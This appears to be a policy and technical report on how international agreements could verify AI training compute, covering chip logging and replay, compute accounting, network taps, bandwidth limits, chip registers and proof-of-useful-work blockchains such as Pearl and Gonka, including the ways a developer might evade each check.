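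Repeating a training run can only come close to reproducing its result, because chips round their numbers. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and different models of chip may round differently. Each update starts from the slightly different weights left by the one before, so the weights in two repetitions of the same run gradually diverge.

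Even a tiny difference in the weights changes their hash completely, so the inspector can't hash the replayed weights and look for a match. Instead, the developer supplies the original weights, whose hash must match the logged one, and the inspector checks that the replay ends within a small distance of them. That distance must be large enough for honest developers to pass but small enough to catch a false account of the training.

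Later researchers showed that forged records could pass the original Proof-of-Learning check. Shavit's problem is also harder than the one Jia and colleagues addressed. Unlike a thief who claims someone else's model, a developer hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript, and it might be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

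One safeguard is to make the chip log a hash of the data and settings before training begins, so that the developer can't choose them later to fit a snapshot. This works less well for reinforcement learning, because the model may generate its own data during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

How long the replay takes depends on how often the developer saves its weights. Suppose snapshots divide a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 equal segments. If 5% of the segments are false, an inspector has to replay 59 for a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment. On 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, one segment takes 2.9 days, so the whole check takes almost six months. With 100,000 segments, the check would take less than two days. But if the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, the developer would have to store about 200,000 terabytes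 of snapshots instead of 2,000.

The replay would happen on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of its transcript. Later it would load the real data into the cluster, which would check the data against the hashes, replay the chosen segments and report whether the developer passed. The inspector would never see the weights or the data.

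### The register, and what replaces Bitcoin's nodes

Random inspection works only if inspectors know which chips exist. Shavit proposes following every AI chip from the factory to its owner and recording each later sale. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so inspectors could monitor production there. If chips went missing on the way, the last recorded holder would be responsible. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk compares such a register with existing ones for nuclear material, company shares and cars.

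The complete scheme would do for training some of what the blockchain does for mining, but by very different means.

| | Bitcoin | Shavit's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Anyone who runs a node | An appointed inspector |
| What they check | Every block | A sample of chips and training segments |
| Effort per check | One hash for the proof of work | Repeating part of the training |
| What they must trust | Their own copy of the software | Chip firmware, the trusted cluster and the register |
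| What the public sees | All the evidence | The inspector's verdict |

Only an appointed inspector can see the transcript, because it would give a rival almost everything needed to copy the model. If inspectors from two countries disagreed about a run, they could not settle the dispute by publishing the transcript.

Trusted hardware is necessary because a false log can look exactly like a true one. A Bitcoin node does not need to know which machine found a hash, since even a dishonest machine can't make a bad hash valid. But a chip's log can't be trusted if the chipmaker has built in a secret way to switch off logging, and Shavit warns that a government might collude with a chipmaker to do this.

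Bitcoin's blockchain automatically covers all mining that earns a reward, whereas Shavit's proposal covers only the chips listed in a register. An inspector could have a 95% chance of catching a training run on listed chips and no chance of catching one on unlisted chips.

In exchange, the inspector would learn much more than someone running a Bitcoin node does. The register identifies the owner, and the transcript can show how much computing a run used, what kind of data went into it and how the finished model performs on tests. The scheme could also help enforce a compute limit, which Bitcoin's record can't do.

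### Accounting for every chip-hour

Shavit's scheme starts from individual chips, while most later proposals start from whole clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking the uses of computing that a country declares and confirming that there are no large undeclared ones. Undeclared work could take place in a known data centre whose records omit it, or in a hidden data centre.

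Inspectors could use compute accounting to look for unrecorded work in known data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that records what its chips did, lets inspectors verify the entries, and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. The record resembles the company ledgers in the previous section, but inspectors could rerun some of the jobs.

For example, a cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose inspectors can confirm how it used 6.9 million of them. At 40% utilisation, the other 300,000 would be enough for:

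300,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but three such months would total 1.3 × 10^24, so accounting for 96% of the time would not be enough to enforce that limit. Inspectors also need to know how fast each declared job could have run. If a developer reports ten hours for a job that took eight, it can use the other two for undeclared work.

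### Logging outside the chip

Newer designs are meant to avoid relying on the AI chip's own record of its activity. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices called network taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a cluster. The taps would hash all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash.

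Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a fuller design. The developer keeps the data and gives the inspector only the hashes. The inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer loads the matching data into a sealed area inside its own data centre. Three small clusters there each repeat the work. The developer trusts one cluster, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters release a result only if all three agree.

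The three clusters replace Shavit's single trusted one because Cankaya doubts that rival countries could ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that someone at a factory can sabotage a chip without changing its visible layout. Arms control experts have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Because the three clusters check each other, the design is a little closer to Bitcoin's network of nodes, though the three parties would still be appointed.

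Different chips would have to produce matching results, which is possible if the software fixes the order of every addition. Even then, a mismatch might come from a fault or a cosmic ray instead of cheating. Cankaya thinks the two sides would need to agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches, since otherwise a cheat could dismiss them all as malfunctions. Guards or cameras would also have to make sure nobody rewired the taps.

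The taps could miss undeclared data that was already on the chips when monitoring began. One remedy is to overwrite everything in a machine's memory and have an inspector confirm it. The hardware firm Amodo has tested this. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, estimates that wiping a machine with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write, or about 43 minutes without the disks. A daily wipe would therefore take up 3% of the machine's time without disks, but would leave no time for work with them.

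### A prototype that limits bandwidth

The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart suggest would separate inference from training without anyone reading the data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), using two computers with two A100 chips each. Training sent roughly 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between the computers, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second.

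The suggested limit on data transfer is one megabyte per second. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the updates from a single training step come to about 1.34 terabytes, which would take 15.5 days to send at that speed. Without the limit, a step takes about ten seconds.

They also tried a training method in which the computers exchange updates only every 500 steps. This cut traffic by a factor of about 100, but the bursts still far exceeded the limit and set off the alarm. At one megabyte per second, training the larger model this way would take about 270 times as long as normal. Better methods of distributed training could shorten the delay, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard this as the main threat to the approach.

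They estimate that a company could install their software in a couple of person-weeks. But the software runs on the company's own machines, so a dishonest company could easily falsify the readings. Amodo has built a prototype that enforces the limit with separate network hardware. Neither version would stop a group of chips from training a small model among themselves. The experiment also did not test reinforcement learning, which may need much less traffic than ordinary training because it consists largely of inference. It used four chips and small models, so it is weak evidence about a site with 100,000 chips.

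### How soon governments could use it

A brief from the United Nations (2025) lists the amount, use and location of computing among the things governments could verify now or soon. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic and thought most methods needed years of research. They estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in under two years. Physical inspections could begin immediately if countries let inspectors in.

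Prototypes of network taps and bandwidth limits now exist, but no one has shown that a complete system can withstand a determined government. Cankaya is aiming for a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Cankaya is still asking other engineers to find flaws in the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* names whistleblower programmes as one of the few measures nearly ready. They need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

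Hidden chips may be the hardest problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focused more on controlling known sites than on finding unknown ones. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, which left about 3.4 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs only about 19,500 H100s for 150 days, equal to about 0.1% of the world's leading AI chips.

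Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments could still track new chips, because so few companies can make them or their essential parts. Only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Tracking production would stop the hidden stock from growing. To find chips that companies have already bought, governments would need owners to declare them and would have to check those declarations against sales records, building permits and reports from whistleblowers.

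## Public networks that check AI computation

Shavit's scheme and its successors need inspectors or hardware that both sides trust, while Bitcoin needs neither because anyone can check a block. Several projects have tried to put AI computing on a Bitcoin-like network, mainly so that miners' electricity produces something useful. Such a network might also give the public a running count of AI computing.

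### Mining by multiplying matrices

A proof of useful work is a proof of work whose computation also has value in itself. Dikshit, Emami and colleagues (2025) reviewed such schemes in *SoK* and found many designs but little practical relevance. One difficulty is that miners who choose their own task may choose an easy one.

Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, propose a solution for the operation that takes up most of AI computing. A matrix is a table of numbers, and AI chips spend much of their time multiplying one by another, such as a layer of a model's weights by a batch of inputs. In their design, a miner does the following:

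1. Choose two matrices, A and B, and hash them together with a random value that has only just become public, such as one from the latest block.
2. Use the hash to generate two matrices of random noise, E and F, and add them to A and B.
3. Multiply the noisy matrices in small square tiles, adding up each tile of the answer step by step. Hash the running totals along the way. A hash below the network's target wins the block.
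4. Remove the noise to recover the product of A and B.

The last step uses this identity:

A·B = (A + E)·(B + F) − A·F − E·(B + F)

With single numbers in place of matrices, say A = 3, B = 5, E = 2 and F = 4, it gives 45 − 12 − 18 = 15.

If the noise were completely random, removing it would take two more full multiplications, so an honest miner would do three times as much work as a cheat who wanted only the reward. Komargodski and Weinstein therefore build each noise matrix from two thin strips of random numbers. If A and B are 8,192 by 8,192 and the strips are 64 wide, multiplying by a strip takes 1/128 of the work of a full multiplication.

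But thin strips would let a miner cheat by filling A and B with zeros. The noisy product would then be E·F, which takes little computation, so the miner has to hash the running totals instead of the final answer. In the example there are about 2.1 million totals, and each depends on multiplying two tiles that look random even if A and B are all zeros. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture, but have not proved, that nobody can compute all the totals much faster than by doing the full multiplication. Anyone who found a shortcut could win blocks with less work, and the network's hash rate would overstate how much computing it does.

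Other computers check a winning hash by repeating the work behind it. Verifying AI work usually takes about as much computation as doing it, but the check is practical because the network ignores losing hashes.

In theory, the extra work becomes negligible as the matrices grow, but in tests on matrices the size of those in two large language models, the whole procedure took 8% to 34% longer than Nvidia's standard software. It also works only with whole numbers. Some models can answer questions using whole numbers, but training normally needs fractions, which cause the same rounding problem as in Shavit's replay.

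### What Pearl's hash rate counts

Komargodski and Weinstein co-founded Pearl, a network that uses their method. It launched in late April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026). Basis Desk's *Pearl Unveils AI Proof-of-Useful-Work Blockchain* (2026) reports that Pearl's software is a modified copy of Bitcoin's and that its developers plan an upgrade to handle fractions.

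Pearl has a public hash rate, like Bitcoin. It was 24 EH/s at the end of May 2026, according to Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, and 45.5 EH/s on 19 July, according to Kryptex's *PRL mining pool* (2026). A Pearl hash is a different calculation from SHA-256, so these figures can't be compared with Bitcoin's 1,039 EH/s. But Basu's data suggest that an H100 makes about 600 × 10^12 Pearl hashes per second, so the July figure corresponds to:

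45.5 × 10^18 / (600 × 10^12) ≈ 76,000 H100s

That is nearly four times as many as a developer would need to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 150 days. Most of Pearl's miners seem to use gaming cards, which lack the fast links needed to carry out such a run in the usual way. Still, within three months of Pearl's launch, the public could use its blocks to estimate a large amount of AI-capable computing without inspectors.

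The estimate does not show that any of these chips were running AI models. Basu wrote a mining program that multiplied random matrices and had nothing to do with AI, and a mining pool accepted 44 of its results. Pearl's nodes check that the matrices contain whole numbers from −64 to 64 and that the miner multiplied them correctly, but they do not check where the matrices came from.

Basu also looked at 8,012 machines in a pool with about 21% of Pearl's hash rate. All of them could have run AI models, but the most common mining program appeared to contain no code for doing so. Basu concludes that Pearl's network does no useful AI computing, which goes beyond the evidence from one pool and a text search of one program. Miners do have a reason to leave out the AI work, because Basu estimates that running a model at the same time would reduce their hash rate by 10% to 30%.

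Miners could easily get around a rule that rejected matrices that don't look like a model's weights. Basu found that random numbers drawn from a bell curve resemble real weights closely enough to pass a simple test, and they take no extra work to produce. Even genuine weights would not reveal what the model was for. Komargodski and Weinstein also describe how a miner could keep its matrices secret with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs. Pearl's hash rate therefore counts matrix multiplications that miners submit for a reward, whatever their purpose.

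Some miners may have taken chips off AI work to join Pearl. The price of renting cheap graphics cards rose 38% after the mining program came out, and Basu describes a miner who moved five cards from an AI rental service to Pearl.

Another network, Gonka, measures capacity separately from useful work. At the end of each period, all its machines join a short sprint in which they run a language model repeatedly and look for outputs close to a target. About one attempt in 900 succeeds, according to Gonka, so the number of successes shows roughly how many attempts a machine made. Between sprints, the machines do AI work for customers. Coinlive (2026) put the network at close to 14,000 H100-equivalents in February 2026. Sprints are better evidence of AI capacity than Pearl's hash rate, because the machines have to run an AI model, but they can't show what the machines do the rest of the time.

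### Whether AI companies would join

Bitcoin's hash rate covers nearly all Bitcoin mining because miners can't earn the reward anywhere else. AI companies can earn money from customers without joining a network like Pearl, so the public count would not include computing done by companies that stayed out.

*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) gives the strongest argument that companies would join such a network. Pass wrote it while consulting for Pearl. In the paper's model, competing firms can mine, run inference for customers, or do both at once. If mining rewards are large enough, firms that do both can sell inference below cost and make up the difference from mining. Firms outside the network can't match their prices and have to join or close. The hash rate would then cover the entire inference market, though it might also include some pure mining.

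The rewards would have to exceed 30% of all spending on inference if doing both at once takes 1.3 times as much computing per answer as inference alone, which is Pass's illustrative figure. By Basu's figures, Pearl pays $1.63 million a day in rewards, or about $590 million a year. Even if the world spent only $10 billion a year on inference, the rewards would have to exceed $3 billion, about five times what Pearl pays.

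Large rewards would also lead to more AI computing, which is a drawback if a government wants the network's measurements to help slow AI down. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) models the reward as a subsidy that lowers the price of useful computing, so customers buy more of it. Whether total electricity use rises depends on how strongly they respond to the lower price. Recent studies of cloud computing suggest that a 1% price cut raises demand by about 0.5% to 0.9%. Suppose the response is 0.75%, and the reward equals 10% of what customers were spending. In the model, replacing ordinary mining with useful work would then cut total electricity use by about 3% but increase useful computing by 7%.

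Pass's argument also assumes that firms care only about profit. A developer with a secret training run would lose money by staying out of the network, but a run of 10^26 FLOP costs only about $70 million. A company willing to break a treaty would be very unlikely to reveal its run to save part of that amount.

### Training runs over the internet

In other public projects, volunteers or paid participants train a model together over the internet. Outsiders know which model the participants are training, and often what data they use. The table shows four of these runs, with training compute calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The figures for the first three come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), and those for the last come from *Agora* (2026).

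| Model | Who could take part | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Psyche Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with suitable chips | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone with suitable chips | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

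INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. Pluralis-8B took 40 days and had 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Participants in Covenant-72B were each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which excludes most hobbyists.

All four are tiny by current standards. Covenant-72B, the largest, used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which the data centre at Abilene could do in ten minutes. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 3,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

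An open project has to detect participants who submit worthless or copied work. In Covenant-72B, each participant trains its own copy of the model on assigned data for 30 steps, then uploads the changes to its weights. A validator tests some of these updates by measuring the model's error on small samples of text with and without each update. It also compares the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data. If the update improves the model more on the other data, the participant gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work.

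This takes much less computing than replaying part of the run, as an inspector would in Shavit's scheme. But the score measures how much an update helps the model, not how many operations it took. A participant who produced the same update with half the computing would get the same score. Outsiders therefore have to calculate the run's training compute from the model's size and data, as in the table.

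Other systems split a model's layers among participants, so that one participant's output becomes the next one's input. A single false result can then corrupt all the later ones. *SENTINEL* (2026) places verifier machines between the stages to catch such errors. In tests, it scored over 90% on a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Unlike Bitcoin, it requires participants to trust the verifiers.

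The methods that make public training runs possible also make private runs easier to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can easily detect a single large data centre, but that newer methods may let developers train across several distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites. A company could do this over its own network without publishing anything.

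Compression weakens limits on bandwidth too. Sending a full update to Covenant-72B's weights, about 288 GB, would take more than three days at one megabyte per second, the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. Covenant-72B's software compresses the update to about 2 GB, which would take 33 minutes to send. Participants also have to download one another's updates, so the limit would still slow training, but much less than without compression.

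### Chips that run on tokens

A government could require AI chips that work only within a public network, instead of rewarding companies for joining one. In one design, each group of chips has a blockchain wallet that holds tokens. To perform a set number of operations, the chips must first "burn" a token by sending it to an address that nobody can spend from. When the wallet is empty, the chips stop or slow to a small fraction of their normal speed.

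If one token covered 10^20 operations, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would burn a million tokens, and anyone could count them on the blockchain. A government could also cap total computation by limiting how many tokens it issues each year.

The design resolves the objection about voluntary participation only for chips with the lock. The roughly 20 million leading AI chips that companies already own were built without it. Even for new chips, the evidence would be easier to fake than Bitcoin's. A chip has to confirm that its token is gone, and an operator who could send it a false confirmation could run the chip without giving up a token. That computing would never appear on the blockchain. The reliability of the count would therefore depend on the lock, much as the reliability of Shavit's logs depends on the firmware.

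The blockchain would not show what the computing was for, since training and inference would burn the same tokens. A company could also divide a run among many wallets, so the issuer would need to record who received the tokens. The issuer could also shut down a company's or country's AI by withholding tokens. Neither the United States nor China would give the other that power, so they would have to issue the tokens jointly, and either could then block the other's supply.
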